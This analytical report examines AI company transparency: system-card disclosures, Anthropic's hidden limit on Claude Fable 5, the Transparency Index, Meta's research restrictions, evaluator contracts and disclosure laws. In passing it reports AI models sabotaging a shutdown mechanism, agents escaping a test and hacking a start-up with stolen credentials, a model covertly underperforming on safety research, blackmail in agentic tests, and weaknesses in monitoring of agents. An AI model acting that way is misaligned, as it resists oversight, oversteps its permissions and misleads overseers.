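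Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, thought the backlash would probably make other companies less open about their own models. Anthropic had hoped for the opposite. Michael Gerstenhaber, a product manager there, told Goldman before the launch that publishing the company's safety standards would pressure every developer to improve.

Goldman's examples of secrecy don't support her prediction, because they came before the backlash and must have had other causes. Google published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model in March 2025. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying it was not a "frontier" model.

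They also drew criticism for it. One expert called Google's card "meager", and British lawmakers addressed the delay, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). A result left out of a card may also become public anyway. Within days of the Opus 4 launch, the research firm Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down. A company that expects outsiders to find a fault may prefer to publish it first, with its own explanation.

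Anthropic kept publishing such tests after the backlash. Its *System Card Addendum* (August 2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 has a section on "agentic misalignment", the company's term for harmful behaviour of this kind by a model that acts on its own. Anthropic therefore seems to have judged the backlash worth bearing.

### A hidden limit on AI research

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page card. Within hours, readers found a paragraph about a limit on using the model to develop other advanced language models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the passage, which gives the design of AI chips and of systems for training large models as examples of work the limit covered.

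Fable 5 already had limits on cybersecurity and biology. When its filters caught a risky request in either field, a weaker model took over and the user saw a notice. For AI development, Fable 5 would still answer, but less well, and the user would see no notice. According to the card, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic could alter the user's request, adjust the model's internal activity while it worked, or apply a small amount of extra training that made it worse at these tasks. The company expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

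Anthropic argued that its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, and that the limit would avoid helping those most willing to break the ban. Critics quoted in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) objected to both the limit and its secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, found it "appalling" to lose access for his work without being told. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic would still use the model for its own AI research while sabotaging everyone else's.

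Anthropic gave way the next day and apologised. From then on, requests that triggered the limit would visibly go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and programmers who used Fable 5 through their own software would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 has a note about the change, dated 11 June. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) points out in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the critics got only part of what they wanted. Anthropic kept the limit itself, now citing national security as well as its terms of service.

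Anthropic warned that the change might cause its filters to catch more harmless requests while it refined them. A visible limit is probably also easier to get around, though no one has published a measurement of this. Suppose the filter catches nine out of ten banned requests. A rival who asks once has a 10 percent chance of a full answer, and if the limit is hidden, she can't be sure whether she got one. If the limit is visible, she can reword the request until the notice stops appearing. With five independent attempts, her chance of at least one full answer is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. Real attempts would not be independent, because a good filter would catch most rewordings of the same request. Anthropic could also suspend customers who kept trying.

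A hidden limit also harms honest users. If the filter caught a researcher's harmless request by mistake, the researcher would get a poor answer and might build on it without knowing. Once people know that hidden limits exist, anyone who gets a weak answer has to wonder whether a limit caused it.

This looks like disclosure working as intended. Users learned of a policy they disliked and complained, and the company changed it within two days. Anthropic was also criticized more for the policy than for disclosing it, whereas in the blackmail case critics attacked it over the results of its own safety tests. But a less scrupulous company could conclude from both episodes that it should disclose less. If Anthropic had left the paragraph out, users might not have discovered the limit for months.

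Sales figures are unlikely to show what the backlash cost Anthropic. According to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page by the software vendor Bike4Mind, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June because of a US export-control directive. Any fall in use that month could therefore have been unrelated to the system card. Less than three months later, Anthropic published another *System Card* (2026), for Claude Fable 5.1.

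### Did companies become less open?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index offers a broader test of Goldman's prediction. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score large developers on 100 questions about what they disclose, from their training data to their models' effects on society. The average score rose in 2024 and then fell almost to its original level, but the researchers changed their methods each time.

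| Edition | Average score | How the researchers gathered information |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 | They searched public documents and let companies respond |
| May 2024 | 58 | Companies submitted reports, often with new information |
| December 2025 | 40 | Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled the other six |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, also added topics such as how companies monitor models after release, and made several questions harder. It scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and all four did badly, with scores between 14 and 32. Without them the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for about half of the apparent fall.

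Some of the remaining decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. OpenAI lost 14 points, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon each lost six or fewer. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

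Little of this looks like a reaction to the blackmail headlines. Meta never published a technical report for Llama 4, but it released that model in April 2025, a month before Opus 4. The companies were most secretive about their training data, computing power, and how people use their models. They still tended to publish the results of risk tests, though often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. If companies had become afraid of alarming headlines, they would probably have stopped publishing those results first.

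Wan and colleagues suggest a different motive. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, landed in the middle of the ranking. The researchers suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low place but gain little from a high one. This is a sensible guess, but it rests on five scores. Unlike Grossman's apple buyers, most chatbot users evidently do not assume the worst about anything a company leaves out.

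Business customers may demand more disclosure. The three top-scoring companies in the index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, and IBM's 95 is the highest score in the index's history. Buyers who must answer to their own lawyers and regulators have good reason to ask where a model's data came from. Openness may help these three companies sell, although they may also have fewer secrets that a rival would want.

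Disclosure is much rarer among Chinese developers. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021, and could match published safety results to only 31 of them, or 3.6 percent. Only nine models had results by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests in private. This secrecy probably has little to do with Anthropic's experience, because the count covers more than four years of releases before the Opus 4 card.

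### Why Meta stopped naming its sources

Disclosures about training data carry the most obvious legal risk. In February 2023, Meta's paper on LLaMA, its first major language model, listed the sources of the model's training data and the share that came from each. One source was a collection of books, many still under copyright. In July a group of book authors sued Meta, and their complaint cited the paper. Meta's report on Llama 2, released less than two weeks later, described the training data only in general terms.

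Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, traced what happened next. They scored the documents for 41 model releases on 24 questions about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. An AI model did a first pass, and both researchers then checked every score. Three of the Llama releases scored as follows:

| Release | All questions (out of 24) | How Meta acquired its data (out of 7) | How Meta processed its data (out of 3) |
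|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Llama 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 0 | 3 |

The lawsuit probably came too late to explain the vague wording in the Llama 2 report, which Meta must have largely finished by then. But other copyright cases against AI developers had already begun, so Meta's lawyers could have anticipated a lawsuit. Such cases can be expensive. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one brought by authors.

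Competition is the main alternative explanation for why companies withhold details of their training data. A good mix of data is expensive to find, and rivals can copy it if it is published. In March 2023, before any book authors had sued it, OpenAI cited competition as one reason for withholding details of the data and hardware behind GPT-4.

Fear of competitors would lead a company to hide both where its data came from and how it cleaned the data, while fear of lawsuits from authors would mainly lead it to hide the sources. With Llama 3.1, Meta again explained its cleaning methods, which are useful to competitors, but it still didn't name its sources. This suggests that legal risk is the reason for Meta's continued silence about sources, although three releases are very little evidence.

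Competition seems to matter more across the industry. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases from ten model families and checked which questions the documents for each release answered. Between one release and the next, 38 answers were dropped and 28 were added. Ten of the dropped answers were about computing power. A competitor can learn a good deal from that information, but it has no obvious use to an author in a copyright case. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over several releases, while the score for Microsoft's Phi models rose from 5 to 9 and then fell to 3. These counts can't establish anyone's motive, because a busy team that forgot to copy a paragraph from the last report would produce the same figures.

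None of the 41 releases came with enough information to show how far the training data overlapped with the test questions, so outsiders can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorization. A novelist who wants to know whether a later Llama model was trained on her books has less information than the authors who sued Meta in 2023. Those authors might never have had a case if Meta hadn't disclosed its sources at first, but that disclosure probably made it harder for others to bring similar cases.

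### Has candour cost anyone customers?

Apart from the legal risk over training data, the known harms to AI companies from disclosure are mostly hostile headlines, angry posts and an apology. Both of Goldman's articles quote or describe critics of Anthropic, but neither identifies a customer or investor who left. In June 2026, thirteen months after the blackmail headlines, Anthropic was worth $965 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Disclosure therefore did not ruin the company, but it could still have done substantial harm, because a company growing that fast could lose many customers without outsiders noticing.

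OpenAI has also continued to publish bad news. In July 2026 it said that its models had hacked a start-up. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site highly critical of the company, describes an uproar over OpenAI's safety practices and dismisses the company's appointment of a safety researcher to its nonprofit board in September as a possible "PR move". OpenAI may have had little choice about the July announcement, because the start-up could have revealed the attack itself. But OpenAI also published more unflattering findings in September, and in November it published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which describes how one of its models did worse work on some safety research without saying so.

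OpenAI probably wouldn't have published that report if it had concluded, from Anthropic's experience or its own, that such reports did a company too much harm. New disclosure laws and negotiations with outside evaluators may have influenced OpenAI, so its behaviour doesn't prove that publishing unflattering results does little harm. But it is evidence against the prediction that a backlash against one company will stop others from publishing theirs.

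A developer might also respond to a backlash by publishing fewer of its bad results, which would be harder to detect. Suppose it runs 50 safety tests on each new model and gets ten bad results every time. Before the backlash it publishes eight of the ten, and afterwards only four. Its cards would still contain bad news, and readers would probably conclude that its newer models were safer. Only someone who could compare the cards with the full list of tests would know that the company was withholding more.

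## When does exposure lead companies to restrict researchers?

The few people who can compare a company's published results with its full list of tests are mostly its own researchers and the outside evaluators it lets in. The company controls what both groups may study, keep and publish, and an embarrassing disclosure gives it a reason to tighten those rules. Meta has the longest record of such restrictions, but some of its best-known ones began before the leak that seems to explain them.

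### Meta before and after the Haugen leak

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving the company in 2021. The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories about them that September. Some of the documents concerned the program that ranks posts in people's feeds. From 2018 it had scored posts by the responses they were likely to attract, with one point for a like and 30 for a substantial comment. Facebook's researchers had warned that this rewarded posts that made people angry. Other documents concerned Instagram, which the company also owns. In one survey, 32 percent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse.

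Facebook replied that the newspaper had misrepresented small studies that could not show cause and effect. It added that for 11 of the 12 problems studied, girls who had the problem were more likely to say Instagram helped than to say it made things worse.

Haugen's leak probably caused two restrictions. She had found much of her material in internal forums that any employee could read. In October 2021 Facebook closed some of its safety forums to staff who did not work on safety, and the manager who announced this mentioned recent leaks.

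The other restriction was on the research itself. In September 2025 the Washington Post reported on documents that four current and former Meta employees had given to Congress. The employees said that about six weeks after Haugen's disclosures, Meta changed its rules for research on sensitive subjects, including children. It advised researchers to avoid words such as "illegal" and to involve lawyers, because courts usually keep conversations between lawyers and clients confidential. Jason Sattizahn, who had studied Meta's virtual reality products, said his manager made him delete a recording of a teenager saying that someone had sexually propositioned his ten-year-old brother.

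Meta called this a false narrative. It said it had approved nearly 180 virtual reality studies on social issues since the start of 2022, and that privacy law requires companies to delete data about children under 13 collected without a parent's consent. That could explain why someone deleted the recording, but not why researchers should avoid the word "illegal". The number of approved studies also doesn't show which questions the lawyers had removed.

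In October 2025, a judge in Washington, DC, gave the employees some support when she found evidence that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings about teenagers to reduce the company's legal liability. She ruled that Meta could not keep those communications confidential. Meta said they were routine legal discussions and that nobody had destroyed any findings.

Three other restrictions had begun before the leak:

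- In 2020 Meta halted a study in which people stopped using Facebook for a week and then reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Reuters found this in court filings in November 2025. Meta said the study's method was flawed, while the filings describe staff who thought the results were valid.
- In August 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of researchers at New York University who ran the Ad Observatory, a project that collected political advertisements from volunteers' browsers.
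- CrowdTangle, a tool that showed journalists and researchers which public posts were spreading, closed in August 2024. But Facebook had broken up the team behind it in early 2021.

The halted study had a weakness, since people who know they have given up Facebook may say they feel better because they expect to. A company that wanted the answer could have run a better version, but Meta called off the work.

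Juries have since seen some of Meta's internal research. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that the company had misled people about the safety of its products and ordered it to pay $375 million. The same month, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing their products. Neither jury had to decide why Meta had halted a study or closed a researcher's account, so the verdicts don't settle whether it suppressed research. But they give every company a reason to avoid studies that could appear in court, as Polinsky and Shavell's model of testing would predict.

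Without the leak, Meta's researchers might have worked more freely, but the public would have seen little of what they found, and executives could still have halted studies as they did in 2020. The leak gave parents and courts information that Meta had kept to itself. If it also led lawyers to keep researchers from asking about young children in virtual reality, some of the harm fell on children whom the published research could not help. There is no good estimate of how much research Meta would otherwise have done, so it is hard to say which effect was larger.

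### What outside evaluators may publish

AI companies have begun to restrict outsiders they invited in. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed the hacking of the start-up Hugging Face. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a testing ground and used stolen credentials to break into the start-up's servers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited reporting and research suggesting that the company may have limited the independent audit and that the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged.

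That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. Both companies were planning to take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to an employee's. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people who knew about the talks. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to these sources, both companies still wanted strict control on 5 October, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

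The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Staff might be less candid with an evaluator if a colleague were watching. A ban covering evaluators' whole organisations would have prevented projects such as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month.

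The fear of leaks is reasonable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A harder problem arises when a trade secret is also evidence about risk. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic lists information about computing power and training among the things it considers commercially sensitive. An evaluator needs both kinds of information to predict how fast a company's models will improve.

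Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received workspace and equipment at the company, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The companies kept different powers over what these and other evaluators publish:

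| Agreement | Who decides whether to publish | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic with METR | METR | Require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic with evaluators new to its models | Anthropic reviews and signs off reports | Refuse to approve a report |
| OpenAI with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | The assessors | Redact confidential information and request delays |

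METR is not subject to a veto, a point that *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) also emphasises. This is a considerable improvement on what the companies reportedly wanted in early October. But Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps the right to approve newcomers' reports while they learn how its models work. If an inexperienced evaluator misread a test, Anthropic could correct the mistake by publishing a reply, without any power to stop the report.

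Delays could matter as much as redactions. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 less than three months after Fable 5, so a report held back for three months might describe a model that most customers no longer used.

Money and access also give companies influence over evaluators. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and concedes that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). METR accepts no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it does accept access to models and free use of them. Even if a company cannot veto a report, it can decline to invite the evaluator back. This has not happened to METR so far. In March 2026, METR reported new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and seven months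 later Anthropic gave it employee-like access.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust. It later said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific violations.

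The three published a letter in their defence on 8 October. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it had fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and that its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety before the company's near-term interests. The three also denied leaking concerns to the news site The Information about whether OpenAI could monitor its Astra model.

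These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Even by Korbak's account, OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, not to his doing so. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who carelessly shares confidential details, but it may also use a minor breach as an excuse to remove a critic. To tell which happened here, an outsider would need to see the messages and the rules, and know how OpenAI had treated other employees who broke those rules.

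The three wrote that abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture" at OpenAI and making colleagues afraid to speak. This could happen even if the dismissals were justified. Employees who hear that a colleague lost his job over contact with an evaluator, but do not know what he did wrong, may avoid contact that the rules allow. The public evidence for this is mainly the word of three people with a grievance. An anonymous staff survey, or a count of the safety concerns employees raised before and after October, would be much better evidence.

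They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or limit what outside auditors could see. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test in which one of its employees and another from Redwood Research found new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. OpenAI kept working with METR and the following month made it one of its four embedded assessors, though OpenAI may have agreed to a narrower scope than METR wanted. The letter may have made it harder for OpenAI to drop METR.

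OpenAI had an earlier dispute with its staff over publishing. Tom Cunningham, an economist there, left in September 2025, frustrated by limits on what his team could publish. He told colleagues that the team was under pressure to act as a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that a company that releases AI has to take responsibility for the results as well as study them. His argument doesn't justify withholding unwelcome findings, though it is a good reason to act on them.

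### Anthropic and the British institute

In September 2026, the same month Amodei promised evaluators freedom, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described fears in Britain that only the US government would review the most advanced models, as well as concerns about how little the Trump administration had disclosed of its own AI security framework.

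METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release that same month, so Anthropic was not avoiding outside tests altogether. Its reasons for declining may have included a legal limit on sharing the model abroad, a lack of time before the launch, or a wish to avoid an unflattering result. A legal limit is conceivable because a US export-control directive had led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June, but that doesn't show that one applied in September.

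Outsiders could narrow down the reason by finding out whether American officials tested the model that the British institute did not receive. If they did, a shortage of time is a less likely explanation and a legal limit is a more likely one. If Anthropic offered the institute its next model, a lasting policy against British testing would be unlikely. Whatever the motive, the effect on the British public is the same, because their government has to rely on someone else's tests.

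### Privacy, trade secrets and reputation

Companies usually defend restrictions by citing privacy or trade secrets, and rarely admit to protecting their reputation. One way to test the stated reason is to offer the company a method that removes the danger it describes. If it still refuses, it probably has another reason.

Facebook defended closing the New York University accounts on grounds of privacy. It said the Ad Observatory's browser extension collected data about people who had not agreed to this, and that an order from the Federal Trade Commission obliged it to act. The concern was not fanciful, since the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had earlier obtained data on millions of Facebook users through an academic's app. But Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect volunteers' personal posts or information about their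 friends. An official at the Commission then wrote to Facebook that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research. Facebook did not restore the accounts, which makes privacy a weak explanation. (Outside testers had little legal protection to fall back on.)

Privacy is an even weaker explanation for Meta's decision to replace CrowdTangle, which covered public posts. Journalists had used it to publish lists of the most popular posts on Facebook, and executives were embarrassed that right-wing commentators often dominated the lists. Facebook correctly objected that likes and comments do not show how many people see a post. Meta's replacement, the Content Library, includes view counts, but it is open mainly to academics and nonprofit researchers who apply, and most news organisations cannot use it. If Meta had been worried only about misleading figures, it could have given journalists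 the view counts.

Trade secrets are harder to check because outsiders cannot inspect a secret without learning it, but an evaluator bound by confidentiality can inspect it without making it public. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, it read the unredacted text and assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope. For its work on another Anthropic report, METR read five passages that the public version left out. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold other evidence. Readers of such a review can trust METR's conclusion about the risk more than the company's claim that the evidence had to stay secret.

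Evaluators can also publish a record of what changed. When Anthropic was about to revise the public version of that report, METR (2026) released its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. In its report on the four companies, METR stated that they had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise. Disclosures like these reveal no company secrets and let readers know whether the redactions matter.

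An evaluator with access can add a lot to a company's public account, as a dispute over one number shows. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public statement was accurate. However, trade secrecy does not explain its wording, because a rival would gain nothing from reading "roughly two". Caution might explain it, as might a wish to seem further from a worrying threshold.

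Evaluators could check whether a company cuts unfavourable passages more often than favourable ones across a whole report. Suppose a draft contains 20 passages that reflect well on the company and 20 that reflect badly on it. If the company removes six of each, it is probably protecting secrets. If it removes one favourable passage and eleven unfavourable ones, it may be protecting its reputation, although bad findings can also contain more technical detail. Only someone who has seen the full draft can make this count, so the contract has to let the evaluator publish the result. OpenAI told Reuters that evaluators are allowed to say when it has made large cuts, but that would not tell readers whether the missing parts were unflattering.

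## What do organisations do when the law requires disclosure?

Companies that invite an evaluator can negotiate what it may publish. A legal duty to disclose leaves them less room to negotiate, but they may still decide that it doesn't apply to them, or that ignoring it would cost less than complying. Laws in New York City and California both leave important decisions to the organisations they regulate. New York City requires employers to publish audits of their hiring software, and California requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

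### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law covers software that scores or sorts job applicants and employees up for promotion. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it on them. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a new violation.

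The auditor has to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of these. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which also contains the detailed rules, gives the example of a tool that screens CVs. Some of its figures are:

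| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| White women | 385 | 197 | 51.2% | 0.98 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.88 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

Black men's ratio is 95/226 divided by 215/412, or 0.81. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can post a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaking that law.

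One selection can change a small group's ratio a lot. If the tool had selected one more Native American woman, her group's ratio would have been 0.90. Auditors may therefore leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2 percent of the data, but they must explain why and publish the group's other figures.

An impact ratio also doesn't show whether the tool chose suitable people. A tool that picked applicants at random would get ratios close to 1.00 in any large group. When a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median, but the employer may use a different cutoff. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 16 are men, a woman's chance of an interview is a quarter of a man's, but the posted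 table doesn't show this.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also do not specify how auditors should get access to a tool, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it. An audit can leave out data from certain periods if the published summary mentions this.

### Who decides whether a tool is covered

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool qualifies if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, the law covers a tool if the employer gives its score 40 percent of the weight, experience 30 percent and an interview 30 percent. If the employer changes the weights to 30, 35 and 35, the law no longer covers the tool, although the software is the same and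 may still lead the employer to reject many of the same applicants. The employer sets the weights, and outsiders rarely see them.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, much as a job seeker would. The students found audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 employers may not all be breaking the law. Some may not use hiring software, and others may use it but believe that the law does not cover it. Their websites look the same as those of employers that are breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Buyers in Dye's model similarly cannot tell why a firm is silent.

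Nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8. Perhaps most hiring tools do well on this measure, or perhaps employers with worse results dropped their tools, decided the law didn't apply to them, or didn't post them. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. If employers dropped biased tools, that would be a success for the law, but the posted audits wouldn't show it.

New York's state comptroller later reviewed the city's enforcement of the law up to June 2025 and concluded that it was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, but most of the calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement,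 NYC Promises Improvements*. One operator told the caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 possible violations, including some that raised doubts about whether auditors were independent. All 32 companies had already posted audits, so neither review covered the far larger number of employers that had posted nothing.

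The department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts that the department will become more aggressive in general under its new commissioner, with more money and staff. That may not help much here if the department keeps waiting for complaints, because applicants who never learn that software screened them don't know there is anything to complain about.

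### When a lawyer advises against posting

Some employers paid for an audit and then kept it private on legal advice, according to auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024).

The advice is easy to understand. American employers can be liable for a hiring practice that screens out one group much more than another, even if they didn't intend to discriminate, unless they can justify it as necessary for the job. Local Law 144 explicitly leaves candidates free to sue, and a posted ratio of 0.6 would give them useful initial evidence. If the city fined an employer the maximum every day for a year, the total would be $546,500. With a 2 percent chance of such a fine, the expected cost of staying silent is about $11,000, while a lawsuit on behalf of thousands of rejected applicants could cost millions.

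This calculation leaves out some risks of silence. A court can order an employer to hand over an audit it never posted, and a jury may think worse of a company that knew about a problem and hid it. A careful lawyer might suggest a confidential trial audit first, so that the employer can repair or replace a bad tool before the official audit. The public would then see only the good result, but applicants would be assessed with a better tool, which is the purpose of the law.

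Posting a good audit also would not protect an employer from every claim. The audits the city requires do not cover age, and in 2025 a federal judge allowed applicants over 40 to pursue a nationwide age discrimination case together against Workday, which makes hiring software.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers even more freedom than New York gives employers. Each large developer writes its own safety framework and must follow it. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation.

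OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet legal disclosure requirements. The framework commits the company to assessing every new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each danger, OpenAI must place the model in one of three risk tiers, which determines the safeguards the model needs.

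In September the Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law at least three times. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had published no tiers for GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra the highest rating, "critical", for cyberattacks. It said the newer framework explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. But according to the Midas Project, the older policy has no assessment for loss of control, and OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test two months earlier.

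OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately. This would not necessarily clear the company, because SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of the risk assessments they carry out under their frameworks.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in. The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies, which resembles the Midas Project's charge, but no court has yet decided what counts as violating a framework under SB 53.

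### Does the law reward vague promises?

OpenAI could have avoided the Midas Project's accusation if its framework had promised only to "assess serious risks as appropriate", because nobody could have compared such a vague promise with the system cards and found something missing. A developer has a reason to write weak promises if it expects fines only for broken ones.

Developers have loosened their policies. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracked under its Preparedness Framework, and allowed itself to relax safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without similar ones. The following month Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its security measures had to stop, shortly before releasing the first of its models that required those measures. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to halt development whenever its safeguards fell short, arguing that stopping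 would achieve little if competitors continued.

None of this is good evidence against SB 53. The first two changes came months before the law passed, and competition explains the third at least as well as fear of a fine does.

A better sign of the law's influence is that both companies now keep two documents. Anthropic published a framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. A company that does this can make its boldest promises in the voluntary document, where breaking them is less likely to bring a fine. That may be better than no bold promises at all, but readers need to know which document is voluntary.

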